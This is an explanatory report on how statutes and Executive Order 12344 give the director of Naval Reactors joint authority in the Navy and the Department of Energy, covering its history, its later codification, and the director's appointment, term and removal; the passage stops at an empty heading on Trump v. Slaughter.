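# The legal basis of Naval Reactors' dual authority in the Navy and the Department of Energy

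## What Naval Reactors is and why it sits in two departments

Naval Reactors, officially the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is the United States government organisation responsible for the nuclear reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It belongs to both the Department of the Navy and the Department of Energy. Its director is "dual-hatted", heading it in both departments through two posts with separate chains of command. Within the Navy, it is part of Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains ships. Within the Department of Energy, it is part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that also includes the nuclear weapons laboratories.

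Naval Reactors' work runs from reactor research to the disposal of spent fuel. In between, the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) lists design, construction, testing, operation and maintenance, along with radiation control, environmental safety and the selection, training and assignment of the people who run the plants. Engineers at headquarters in Washington make all the major technical decisions and write the standards and specifications. Their representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors monitor the contractors' work. By contrast, in civilian nuclear power in the United States, companies design and run the reactors, and a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses them.

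### Size, money and leadership

Naval Reactors looks after 96 reactor plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which supports its latest budget request. These include the plants of 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers, and three platforms for research, development and training. Nuclear-powered ships make up over 35 percent of the Navy's major combatants.

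The federal staff on the Energy side is small for a fleet of that size. The fiscal year 2026 budget paid for 246 full-time posts at headquarters and the laboratory field office. These employees direct far larger workforces. The two design laboratories, the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory in Pennsylvania and the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in New York, employ nearly 8,000 people. About 70,000 more work at the six shipyards that build or service nuclear-powered ships, though not all of them work on reactors. Two of the yards are private and build all the ships, and the Navy owns the other four.

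The government owns the land, buildings and equipment at Bettis and Knolls. A company, known as a management and operating contractor, hires the staff and manages the work under a contract. Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC currently runs both laboratories, along with a training and test site at West Milton, New York, and a facility in Idaho that examines spent fuel. As owner, the government bears the cost of old buildings and contaminated soil. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Environmental Liabilities* that Naval Reactors is responsible for cleaning up the program's Energy-owned sites. The director of Naval Reactors put these liabilities at about $7 billion in 2026.

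Each department pays for its half of the work from its own appropriations, which are laws that allow an agency to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. NNSA funding normally takes two steps each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Congress authorises the funding in the National Defense Authorization Act, then provides the money in the Energy and Water Development appropriations act. The authorisation approves the program, but the agency cannot spend until it has the appropriation.

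For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the Energy side of Naval Reactors $2.134 billion. The request for 2027 was $2.394 billion, about 12 percent more. Its largest item was $692 million for a new building in Idaho to handle spent fuel. An appropriation law can settle more than the total. Under the wording that the Department of Energy proposed for 2027, most of the money would stay available until spent, but the $71.8 million for program direction, which covers federal salaries and running costs, would lapse at the end of September 2028. The wording would also let Naval Reactors acquire land and plant by purchase, construction or condemnation (compulsory purchase).

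The Navy's money comes through its own accounts. HigherGov's *Reactor Components*, an entry in a commercial database of government budgets, lists $399.6 million in the 2026 request for one procurement line, which covers reactor components that take a long time to make. This is well short of the Navy's total spending on nuclear propulsion, because other accounts pay for the ships, crews and shipyard work.

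Both departments help pay for the Columbia class, for example, the Navy's new ballistic missile submarine. The Department of Energy funds the design of the reactor plant and the safety analysis of the first ship's reactor, while the Navy funds the electric drive that turns the reactor's output into motion. Naval Reactors is testing the drive in Philadelphia. Because the reactor has to fit the hull and match the drive, the two departments' schedules have to match, and a single director oversees both schedules.

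Admiral William Houston became director of Naval Reactors on January 10, 2024, when he relieved Admiral James Caldwell at a ceremony where the Secretary of the Navy presided, according to the U.S. Navy's *Secretary Del Toro Presides Over Naval Reactors Change of Command* (2024). The director's term is normally eight years. In the *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, presented to a Senate subcommittee in April 2026, Houston used his Department of Energy title, Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors, and said he was in his third year as director.

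Officials usually justify the arrangement by its safety record. In *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, published in July 2026, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams wrote that American warships had steamed over 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. He was paying tribute to a program he helps to oversee. His claim is also about reactors rather than ships, and the Navy has lost two nuclear-powered submarines at sea, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968.

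### A civilian commission and a Navy that owned the ships

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, before anyone had built a reactor for a ship. The act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to take over from the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime program to build the atomic bomb. It made the commission solely responsible for developing atomic energy. The commission owned the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 rewrote that law to let private companies build and run reactors under licence, but kept nuclear material under the commission's control.

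The Navy therefore could not develop a reactor on its own, although it had ships, shipyards and a Bureau of Ships to design them. The commission had the laboratories, uranium and legal authority to develop one, but no ships to put it in.

Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer in the Bureau of Ships, saw early that the Navy would have to work through the commission. After the war the Navy sent him with a few other officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. Not all of his superiors were enthusiastic. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a naval officer who was then on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations recalls that in 1947 the Navy feared losing any part in nuclear warfare to the Air Force. It therefore put most of its research effort into getting atomic weapons onto aircraft carriers,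 and a nuclear submarine was a much lower priority. Rickover bypassed some of his immediate superiors and obtained a supporting directive from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Chief of Naval Operations.

On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch inside the Bureau of Ships, with Rickover as its head. Wikiwand's encyclopedia article *Naval Reactors* dates his assignment to the Atomic Energy Commission's Division of Reactor Development to February 1949. By the end of that year, according to the Department of Energy, Rickover had arranged an agreement between the Navy and the commission that put him in charge of two reactor projects, one cooled by high-pressure water and the other by liquid metal.

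The liquid-metal project shows what Rickover could do with two posts. General Electric was already developing a liquid-metal reactor at Knolls, the commission's laboratory, and in 1950 Rickover contracted with the company to find out whether the design could drive a ship. The requirement came from the Navy, but the laboratory and the reactor work belonged to the commission. A captain with only a Navy post would have had to persuade the commission to use its laboratory for naval work and wait for its decision. Rickover could bring the Navy's requirement to the commission as one of its own officials.

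The pressurised-water project followed the same pattern. In 1949 Rickover's organisation contracted with Westinghouse to develop the laboratory that became Bettis. The USS Nautilus put to sea with a pressurised-water reactor in January 1955, and the USS Seawolf followed in 1957 with the liquid-metal design. The Seawolf ran successfully until its first refuelling, but experience with the two ships favoured the pressurised-water design, and every later American nuclear warship has used it. Because Rickover controlled both projects, the Navy could try both designs at sea and drop one without two agencies each defending its own reactor.

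Control of the contracts gave Rickover power over industry. According to the foreword to Duncan, companies feared him because he personally controlled very large sums for nuclear research, engineering and construction. This is an insider's account, since its writer calls himself one of "Rickover's boys", but it also describes Rickover as a tyrant who humiliated subordinates.

Rickover's two posts let him move money and laboratories, but the commission post could not protect his naval career. Navy captains who miss promotion to admiral must retire after thirty years, and the officers who chose new admirals left him off the list. He kept his Navy post only because Congress stepped in. In 1953 the Senate, which has to confirm military promotions, held up the entire list of new admirals. Robert Anderson, the Secretary of the Navy, then ordered a special selection board, which promoted Rickover.

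In *Nuclear Navy*, an AEC-sponsored history, Hewlett and Duncan (1974) set out to identify the method behind these results so that other programs could copy it. They admit in the preface that neither Rickover nor his staff had been able to define it. Rickover was still in charge when the book came out, twenty-five years after he took up the commission post.

### From the commission to the Department of Energy

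Congress broke up the AEC in a 1974 law that took effect in January 1975, while Rickover was still in charge of Naval Reactors. Civilian reactor licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the rest, including the civilian half of Naval Reactors, went to the Energy Research and Development Administration. In 1977 the Department of Energy Organization Act made that agency part of a new cabinet department.

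The current text of section 309 of the 1977 act, printed in the U.S. Code under the heading *Naval reactor and military application programs*, is a single sentence. It transfers the Division of Naval Reactors to the Department of Energy and describes the division as responsible for research, design, development, health and safety in naval propulsion plants and in "assigned civilian power reactor programs". The civilian wording reflects a sideline of Rickover's organisation, which had also built the country's first civilian power reactor, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania.

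The sentence ends by deeming the division a unit established by the 1977 act. Section 643 of the act lets the Secretary of Energy reorganise the department freely, except that the Secretary may not abolish units the act established. A Secretary who wanted to close the division would therefore have to ask Congress.

The 1977 version of the law placed the division under an assistant secretary. Congress changed that in the 1999 law that created the NNSA, and since March 2000 the division has been under the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who is also the NNSA's administrator. The Department of Energy says the organisation kept its dual responsibility and basic structure through all these moves.

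Section 309 of the 1977 act does not mention the Navy or require the head of the Energy division to hold a Navy post. Under the act's text alone, the Secretary of Energy could have put a civilian in charge of the division while the Navy kept its own admiral, leaving the program with two heads.

### Statutes and executive orders

Section 309 is a statute, a law enacted by Congress, and it stays in force until Congress changes it. It is also cited as 42 U.S.C. 7158, which means title 42, section 7158 of the United States Code, where statutes are arranged by subject.

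An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the departments and agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and executive branch officials must follow it. But the President must have power under the Constitution or a statute to issue it, and it cannot override a statute. Any later President can revoke it with a signature.

The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) lists five authorities for Naval Reactors. Two are standing statutes, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the National Nuclear Security Administration Act, and two are the previous year's defence authorisation and appropriations acts, which Congress has to replace annually. The fifth is Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed on February 1, 1982, and which sets out the director's joint post and its powers. For the thirty-three years before that order,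 the joint post had depended on the 1949 agreement and on Rickover's hold over both offices.

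## How unwritten practice became an executive order and then a statute

In November 1981 the Pentagon announced that President Reagan had decided to replace Rickover, the only person who had ever held the joint post. Rickover was 81 and had spent 63 years on active duty, the longest career in the Navy's history, according to Press' *Admiral retired* (1981), a short report in a New Zealand newspaper.

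Vice Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a submariner who had once served on Rickover's staff, took over early in 1982. In an oral history for the Naval Historical Foundation (2000), he explained that neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of Energy could dismiss the director without the other's agreement. When the interviewer suggested that Rickover had designed the arrangement, McKee replied that there was "nothing in writing at the time" and that the rules "had just evolved".

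He was overstating slightly, since the 1977 act did cover the division in the Department of Energy. But it did not provide for one person to head both the Navy and Energy organizations or define the extent of the director's powers, and these mattered most to a successor.

### Putting the practice on paper

McKee helped write down the rules before he accepted the job. He had bargaining power because the administration badly wanted a smooth handover. John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, first suggested that McKee spend six months as Rickover's deputy to learn the work. McKee refused on the grounds that heirs apparent rarely survive. Lehman gave way, and also agreed that the rules would become law before McKee took over.

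McKee worried greatly about the staff, since many people expected Rickover's senior engineers to quit if the administration forced him from office. Most had stayed well beyond the time they owed, for less than industry would have paid them, and a British firm later offered one section head more than $300,000 a year. McKee thought they stayed because they came to believe that the program's principles would not change, and a charter that kept the old rules was one way to assure them of that.

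In McKee's account, the 1982 order "carefully reflected exactly what was in practice at that time". Its text, which the Reagan Library (1982) publishes in full, partly supports him. The opening gives the purpose as "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. The order makes the director a Deputy Assistant Secretary of Energy, a title Rickover already had when he testified to the Senate's Subcommittee on Strategic and Theater Nuclear Forces (1981) nine months earlier. But at least one provision was new, since the order sets a term of eight years and Rickover had been in the post for 33.

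### The shipbuilders and the German art bill

The two private companies that built nuclear ships, Electric Boat and Newport News, did not want these rules in a statute. They had been fighting Rickover for years over claims for extra payment. McKee said a company would finish a ship, submit a claim for cost overruns, and refuse to deliver the ship until the Navy paid. Rickover called the claims fraudulent; McKee thought them "at least spurious". The companies had pressed several administrations to do something about Rickover. Now that he was leaving, they hoped his organisation would become more like the rest of the Navy, which a law fixing the director's powers would have prevented.

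McKee and his allies therefore tried to get the charter into law quietly. They had it added as an amendment to an unrelated bill on captured German war art. Lobbyists for defence companies worked hard against the amendment, McKee said, and it failed. Lehman then telephoned McKee to say he had not been able to get the charter into law, but could ask Reagan to sign it as an executive order. McKee accepted, provided he could keep trying for a statute. Lehman did not object, and McKee suspected that Lehman thought a second attempt would fail too.

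The art bill, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-155* (1982), let the Army return works that it had seized from the German government after the Second World War. These included more than 6,000 pieces that Hitler had commissioned, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US to return Nazi artwork Army took at end of war* (1982). The choice of bill was less odd than it looks because the Armed Services Committees, which also deal with the Navy, handled it in both chambers.

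The bill's dates also fit McKee's story. The House passed the bill on November 4, 1981, before the Pentagon announced Rickover's replacement, and the Senate passed it on February 25, 1982, more than three weeks after Reagan signed the order. If the amendment failed before the order, as McKee said, it failed before the Senate voted on the bill. The final act contains nothing about ships or reactors.

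The companies' motive is easy to believe, but the only evidence that their lobbying helped defeat the amendment is McKee's recollection. He was a participant with a low opinion of the companies' claims, he was speaking long after the event, and he named no lobbyist or member of Congress. He also gave a second reason for the order, which was that the year's cycle of defence bills was ending and there was no time to find another bill. Both reasons may be true.

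### What the order could and could not secure

Reagan signed the order on February 1, 1982, and his staff filed it with the Office of the Federal Register that afternoon. It took effect the same day. Reagan acted on his authority "as President and as Commander in Chief" and cited no statute as the source of that authority.

The order has ten short sections. It describes a single program with one unit in each department and requires that the same person head both units. It then covers the director's appointment and the work of the Energy and Navy units. For the most part, it requires each Secretary to assign a list of responsibilities to the director, rather than granting the director powers directly. The Secretaries already held the underlying powers under various statutes, and the President was instructing them how to delegate those powers.

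This was enough to get McKee started, but any later President could have withdrawn the order. Even under Reagan, McKee did not rely on it alone. Soon after he took over, a retired colleague of Rickover's proposed to the Secretary of Energy that a group of advisers, chaired by the colleague himself, oversee Naval Reactors. The Secretary had no technical background and wanted a way to be confident in the program. McKee told him the idea was unacceptable, and that a Secretary who lacked confidence in the director should find another officer. In the interview, McKee did not mention citing the order. He won the argument by risking his job, which works only when the Secretary wants to keep the director.

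### One sentence in 1984

Congress gave the order the force of statute on October 19, 1984, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1985. This was more than two and a half years after the order, though McKee remembered succeeding "in the following budget cycle".

The provision, section 1634 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-525* (1984), is one sentence of 26 words. It identifies the order by number, date and subject, and provides that the order's terms "shall remain in force until changed by law". It comes between a review of fusion research and a section on nuclear artillery shells.

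Congress adopted the President's order by referring to it in the act, without rewriting, summarising or copying the text. Lawyers call this method incorporation by reference. The act froze the order as it stood on February 1, 1982, and so took away the President's power to change it. The sentence that does this can be called the freezing clause.

The single-sentence provision was politically useful because members had to accept or reject the whole order. A bill that listed the director's powers one by one would have given opponents dozens of phrases to amend, and each change might have narrowed the authority Rickover had exercised in practice.

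Because the statute froze the order's text, the executive branch can no longer correct even small errors in it. The United States Code reproduces the order in its notes and still prints a reference to "navel" propulsion plants, with the right spelling in brackets. That misprint is harmless, but Congress had to deal with a more serious problem in 1999, an outdated line of command.

### If a President tried to abolish the joint post

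Suppose that in 2027 a President signs an order that revokes the 1982 order and directs the Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy to appoint separate heads for the two halves of Naval Reactors.

In 1983, the President could have ended the 1982 order immediately by signing a revocation. Only the 1977 act would have remained, and it allowed the Secretary of Energy to choose a separate head for the Energy division.

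An executive order issued in 2027 to revoke the 1982 order and require two heads for Naval Reactors would fail, because a statute now keeps the 1982 order's terms in force and an executive order cannot override a statute. The two Secretaries would have to follow the statute, which requires a single head.

The freezing clause would have no effect if the new order counted as a change "by law", as the President's lawyers might argue on the ground that an executive order is a kind of law. Presidents could already change the 1982 order by signing another one, and Congress would have had no reason to pass the clause if it meant to leave that power alone.

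A better argument for them would be that the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, so Congress cannot dictate who runs a military program. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to maintain a navy and to make rules for the naval forces. In 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case, which later courts have followed, treats presidential power as weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress. The commander-in-chief argument is even weaker for the program's Energy Department role, because Congress created that department and its laboratories are civilian.

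Winning on the law would not fully settle the dispute, because the freezing clause contains no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. If both Secretaries obeyed the President anyway, Congress could withhold money or hold up nominations, and a displaced director might sue. Resolving the dispute this way could take months or years, with two people running the program in the meantime.

To act lawfully, the President would have to ask Congress for a new statute. It could be as short as the old one and be included in the annual defence bill, as the old one was. The clause protects Naval Reactors from a President acting alone, but not from one who has the support of a majority in Congress.

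### The Clinton appointees

McKee said that shortly after the Clinton administration took office in 1993, its political appointees tried to change parts of the program, "but they ran up against the law".

McKee's story is consistent with how the statute works, but it is thin evidence that the statute stopped the appointees. McKee gave no names and did not say what they wanted to change. He had already handed the post to Admiral Bruce DeMars, so he was probably repeating what others had told him. The appointees would have needed Congress, as McKee said, if they wanted separate heads or a shorter list of powers. But the freezing clause would not have blocked a change to something the order does not cover, and they may have dropped such an idea for some other reason.

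On October 5, 1999, Clinton signed the act that created the NNSA. The act confirmed the order and had to fit an existing joint program into the new agency.

### The 1999 act and the part of the order that it replaced

Section 3216 of the 1999 act, now section 2406 of title 50 of the Code, creates the post of Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors inside the NNSA and requires the director to hold it. Whoever holds the joint post under the 1982 order therefore also becomes a senior NNSA official, without the agency making a separate appointment.

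The 1999 act changes one part of the order, the director's position in the Department of Energy. Under section 6 of the order, the director held the rank of Deputy Assistant Secretary and reported to the Secretary of Energy through the Assistant Secretary responsible for nuclear energy. The director is now a Deputy Administrator of the NNSA and reports to the Secretary through its Administrator. The Navy side is unchanged from 1982, and the director still reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations.

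Congress then provided a second time that the rest of the order would stay in force until changed by law. Under the text reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, section 2406 prevails where it conflicts with the order, as it does on the reporting line, but the order overrides any other conflicting provision of the NNSA's founding law.

Section 2406, for example, gives the director direct access to the Secretary and other senior officials. The order also gives the director direct access to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the department's naval reactor plants. The director keeps this wider right because section 2406 does not provide otherwise.

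Under the new reporting line, the director's reports to the Secretary pass through the Administrator, but the Administrator has no general authority over the director's work. In GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the government's official print, the deputies for weapons and for nonproliferation do their work "subject to the authority, direction, and control of the Administrator". The section on Naval Reactors has no such phrase. The section that sets out the Administrator's authority, also on GovInfo, covers all NNSA programs except the director's functions under the 1982 order.

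### Two changes of address

Congress has since moved the 1984 freezing clause twice without changing its wording. These moves cause most of the confusion over where to find it.

| Date | Act | What happened to the charter |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 1984 | Public Law 98-525, section 1634 | Congress freezes the order. The clause appears in the Code as a note under 42 U.S.C. 7158. |
| October 5, 1999 | Public Law 106-65, section 3216 | Congress changes the reporting line in Energy and freezes the rest again, in 50 U.S.C. 2406. |
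| November 24, 2003 | Public Law 108-136, section 3141 | The 1984 clause moves to 50 U.S.C. 2511. |
| December 18, 2025 | Public Law 119-60, section 3111 | Congress repeals section 2511 and restates the clause as 10 U.S.C. 6102. |

In 2003 Congress gathered scattered rules on the Department of Energy's defence work into one statute, the Atomic Energy Defense Act. Its stated aim was to do this "without substantive amendment", according to the notes in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Under the 2003 act, no transfer may be read as changing a provision's effect.

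U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) made the second move, shifting the Atomic Energy Defense Act into title 10, the part of the Code on the armed forces. The restatement was large, with more than a hundred pages of the printed law between the new section 6102 and the repeal of its predecessor. Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an entry in a legal database, gives the current text, whose 26 words match those of 1984.

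Because the freezing clause is now in title 10, a lawyer can prove what it provides by simply citing the Code. Congress has enacted title 10 itself as law, so its text is binding. It has not done this for title 50, which is an editors' compilation, and a court that found a discrepancy there would go back to the original acts.

The restatement also gives weak support to an argument that Congress accidentally revived the old reporting line through an Assistant Secretary. Section 6102, which dates from 2025, keeps the whole 1982 order in force, including that line, and a later statute normally prevails over an earlier one, in this case section 2406 from 1999. But section 6102 provides that the order shall "remain" in force, which continues the existing position, and Congress left section 2406 in place. Courts also do not assume that Congress meant to change the law when it merely rearranged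 it.

### Cross-references that Congress did not update

Congress did not amend section 2406 when it moved the clause in 2025. Counsel Stack's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* lists the 1999 act as the section's only source, with no later amendments. The section still defines the order as the one in force under section 1634 of the 1984 act and gives the clause's location as the note under 42 U.S.C. 7158. That was correct in 1999 but has been out of date since 2003. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §2406*, which is based on a release of the Code from after the 2025 act, has the same outdated references.

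The stale references probably do no harm. Section 2406 also identifies the order by number and date, so it is clear which document it means, and the Code's editors trace section 1634 through each move to section 6102. Section 2406 has its own freezing clause, which dates from 1999. To give the President back control of the order, Congress would have to change or repeal both clauses, because repealing section 6102 alone would leave the 1999 clause in place.

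Outdated citations are common elsewhere. Naval Reactors' brochure Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) cites sections 2406 and 2511 of title 50 as the office's governing statute, which was correct in June 2025 but wrong by the end of that year. The copy of title 50 that the Government Publishing Office signed electronically in April 2026 still prints section 2511 as if it were in force.

An older practice, followed in Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, is to cite 42 U.S.C. 7158 for the 1984 law. That section is the 1977 provision that moved the division into the Department of Energy. The 1984 clause keeping the executive order in force has only ever been a note beneath it, though such notes have full legal force. *Revision of section 1031*, a legislative draft from June 1986, used the same citation and described the order as "made permanent", which is a little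 too strong because Congress can change the text at any time.

A more serious mistake is to swap the two main statutes. The 1984 act made the order permanent, and the 1999 act made the director a Deputy Administrator of the NNSA, which did not exist in 1984. As of the December 2025 act, the correct citations are 10 U.S.C. 6102 for the clause making the order permanent and 50 U.S.C. 2406 for the director's place in the NNSA.

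## The director's appointment, eight-year term and removal

Sections 2 to 4 of the 1982 order set out who may be director, who appoints the director, how long the term lasts and who can end it. They do not mention dismissal by the President, and Congress did not add a provision on it when it froze the text.

### One person, two appointments

The Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy each appoint the director for their own department, with the Secretary of the Navy going through the Secretary of Defense. Both need the President's approval first. Because section 2 requires the same person to head both units, either Secretary can block a candidate by refusing to appoint them.

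The order, as printed by the Reagan Library, requires the candidate to be "qualified by reason of technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion". It does not specify a degree or a number of years of experience. The two Secretaries and the President judge whether a candidate qualifies, without an examination by an outside board. The rule still excludes a politician, or an admiral who has spent a career in aircraft. It also favours people trained by Naval Reactors, because few others have experience with naval reactors.

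The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired. The word "retired" would have covered Rickover, who had passed the normal retirement age in 1964 and stayed on through a series of two-year extensions. All seven of his successors have been submarine officers on active duty. A civilian director would have no naval rank and receive a salary fixed at appointment.

### Where the Senate comes in

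The order does not require the Senate to confirm the director. However, under Section 4, a naval officer who becomes director must "be nominated for the grade of Admiral", the Navy's four-star rank, and the Senate has to approve every appointment to that rank. Under federal law an officer holds four stars only while serving in a designated position, apart from short gaps and retirement, so each nomination names the job as well as the rank.

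The U.S. Navy announced Houston's nomination for appointment to the grade of admiral "with assignment as director". The trade press tends to shorten this, and Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* treats the vote as confirmation for the post itself. The difference would matter if a President chose a civilian. The Senate would have no rank to approve, so under the order's text a civilian could apparently become director without any Senate vote. By contrast, the NNSA's deputy administrator for defense programs, who oversees nuclear weapons work, always needs Senate confirmation.

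When the nominee is an officer, a delay in the Senate's vote on rank can delay the whole appointment. President Biden nominated Houston in May 2023, about three months before Admiral James Caldwell's eight-year term was due to end. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama was then blocking all senior military promotions in protest at a Pentagon policy that paid travel costs for service members seeking abortions. On December 19, the Senate approved the last 11 four-star nominees delayed by the dispute (Shane, 2023, *Senate OKs 11 four-star nominees, ending ongoing nomination fight*). Houston became director three weeks later.

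The order's literal wording requires only that the officer be nominated, so Houston could perhaps have started as a vice admiral before the Senate acted. The administration instead left Caldwell in place.

### The double-consent rule

Section 3 sets a term of eight years, but allows the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy to end or extend it "with mutual concurrence". McKee remembered this double-consent rule as an agreement between the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, but the text names the Secretary of the Navy and mentions the Secretary of Defense only in the sentence on appointment.

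The double-consent rule follows from the requirement for a single head. Suppose an Energy Secretary wants to replace the director over the cost of a new building. If the Energy Secretary could act alone, the director would lose the Energy post but keep the Navy one. The program would then have two heads, which section 2 forbids, unless the Navy removed the director too. In that case, the Energy Secretary would in effect have decided for both departments. Under the double-consent rule, the Energy Secretary has to persuade the Secretary of the Navy first.

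The two Secretaries can agree to end the director's term for any reason or none, even because they dislike the director's advice on shipyard schedules. The order therefore gives the director no for-cause protection, which would allow removal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.

The same sentence lets the Secretaries extend the term and sets no maximum, so they could in theory keep a director for as long as Rickover served. The order does not let a director stay on automatically if the eight years end before a successor is ready. Caldwell served almost five months beyond his eight years, presumably because both Secretaries agreed to an extension.

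The rule's weakness is that both Secretaries work for the President, who can tell them to agree and can replace a Secretary who refuses to sign. President Nixon did something similar in October 1973 to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Only the Attorney General could dismiss Cox. Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that same evening. The uproar pushed the House towards impeachment.

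A President who wanted to remove a director might face a similar situation on a smaller scale. Because removal requires two signatures, a reluctant Secretary could publicly object or resign. That would make a dismissal politically harder, but would not prevent it.

### The directors since Rickover

Seven people have held the post under the 1982 order.

| Director | In post | Length of service | Reason for leaving |
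|---|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 to October 1988 | 6 years 8 months | Retired |
| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 to September 1996 | 7 years 11 months | Retired |
| Frank Bowman | September 1996 to November 2004 | 8 years 1 month | Retired |
| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 to November 2012 | 8 years | Retired |
| John Richardson | November 2012 to August 2015 | 2 years 9 months | Became Chief of Naval Operations |
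| James Caldwell | August 2015 to January 2024 | 8 years 5 months | Retired |
| William Houston | January 2024 to present | In post | |

The six directors who have left served about seven years on average, and four of them came within about five months of the full eight. That is long for a senior military job; the Chief of Naval Operations has a four-year term. Caldwell served under three Presidents. Biden nominated Houston, who testified to the Senate as director in April 2026, under Trump. Houston's eight years run to January 2032, three years into the next presidency.

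McKee retired about fifteen months early. He was 59, so age did not force him out.

John Richardson left more than five years before his eight-year term ended, the largest departure from the rule. President Obama chose him in 2015 to be Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. Under section 9 of the order, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, so Richardson could not hold both jobs without reporting to himself. Caldwell relieved him in August, and Richardson took up the new post in September.

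The order has no procedure for a director who leaves for a better job. Either Richardson gave up the post voluntarily or the two Secretaries agreed to end his term. The President, the Navy and Richardson all favoured the move, so nobody had a reason to invoke the rule against leaving early. An administration that found a director difficult could avoid the eight-year term in the same way, by offering a promotion that an ambitious officer might well take.

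No President or pair of Secretaries has openly dismissed a director. This is weak evidence that the protection is strong, because it would also be true if no one had seriously tried. The directors also came from a small group of officers with similar careers, and successive administrations seem to have been content with them.

### How courts read a fixed term

Since the nineteenth century, courts have rejected other officials' arguments that a fixed term entitles them to serve all of it. If a President dismissed the director without going through the Secretaries, the director could make the same argument about the eight-year term.

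Lewis Parsons became a federal prosecutor in Alabama in 1890, under a law that gave such prosecutors a four-year term. President Cleveland removed him in 1893, but Parsons refused to accept it and sued for his salary. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court ruled against him. It read the four years as a limit on how long he could serve without a new appointment, not as a promise that he would serve that long. The statute did not expressly bar removal, and the Court declined to infer a bar.

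A more recent case concerned Roger Severino, whom President Trump appointed to a three-year term on the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements. The term began shortly before Trump left office in January 2021, and President Biden removed Severino a few days after taking office, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. In *Severino v. Biden* (2022), Severino argued before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the three-year term left Biden no authority to remove him. He lost there and on appeal.

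Judge Millett (2023), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, started from the presumption that the President may remove an appointee at will. She found nothing in the statute's wording or the council's work to overcome it. The council supervises an organisation that can only advise, so it had no obvious need for independence from the President. A law professor who later served on the same council wrote in Lawfare that Trump had fired her legally on January 21, 2025, despite her three-year term.

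Under these cases, an eight-year term alone gives a director very little protection from removal by a President. The director's position is somewhat better than Severino's because the order also names the two people who may end the term early and requires them to agree. A director's lawyer could argue that this requirement would be pointless if someone else could end the term at any time. The lawyer could add that the law on the Chief of Naval Operations says the officer "serves at the pleasure of the President", while the order on the director does not. Trump dismissed Admiral Lisa Franchetti from that post in February 2025, about fifteen months into a four-year term, and the statute plainly allowed it.

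The government would answer that section 3 limits the Secretaries and does not mention the President. Courts usually require clear language before they find that a law restricts a President's power to remove an official, and it would be unusual to find such language in an order that Reagan signed as commander in chief. The government's reading seems stronger, although no court has ruled on it.

### Officers appointed by department heads

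Parsons and Severino received their posts from a President. The director's appointments come from the two Secretaries, and this gives the director another argument.

The Constitution requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, principal officers, who are the most senior officials. Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of someone other than the President. The director appears to be an inferior officer, because the director answers to both the Secretary of Energy and the Chief of Naval Operations. The method of appointment in section 3 would also be hard to defend if the director were a principal officer.

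In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress gives a department head the power to appoint an inferior officer, it may also limit the power to remove that officer. The Secretary of the Navy had discharged Lyman Perkins, a cadet engineer, because the service had no work for him. A statute barred the dismissal of naval officers in peacetime except by sentence of a court-martial, and Perkins had not faced one, so he won his pay.

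*Perkins* would support the double-consent rule if either Secretary tried to dismiss the director alone, because the rule is a statutory limit on removing an officer whom department heads appoint. But the Navy was a cabinet department when *Perkins* was decided in 1886. It has been part of the Department of Defense since 1949, so its Secretary may no longer count as the head of a department in the constitutional sense. The appointment goes through the Secretary of Defense, which may solve the problem.

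The other complication is that Perkins lost his whole naval career, while an admiral whom the President relieves as director would remain a naval officer and then take another assignment or retire. The law that protected Perkins does not stop a President from moving officers between jobs, which commanders do routinely.

### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

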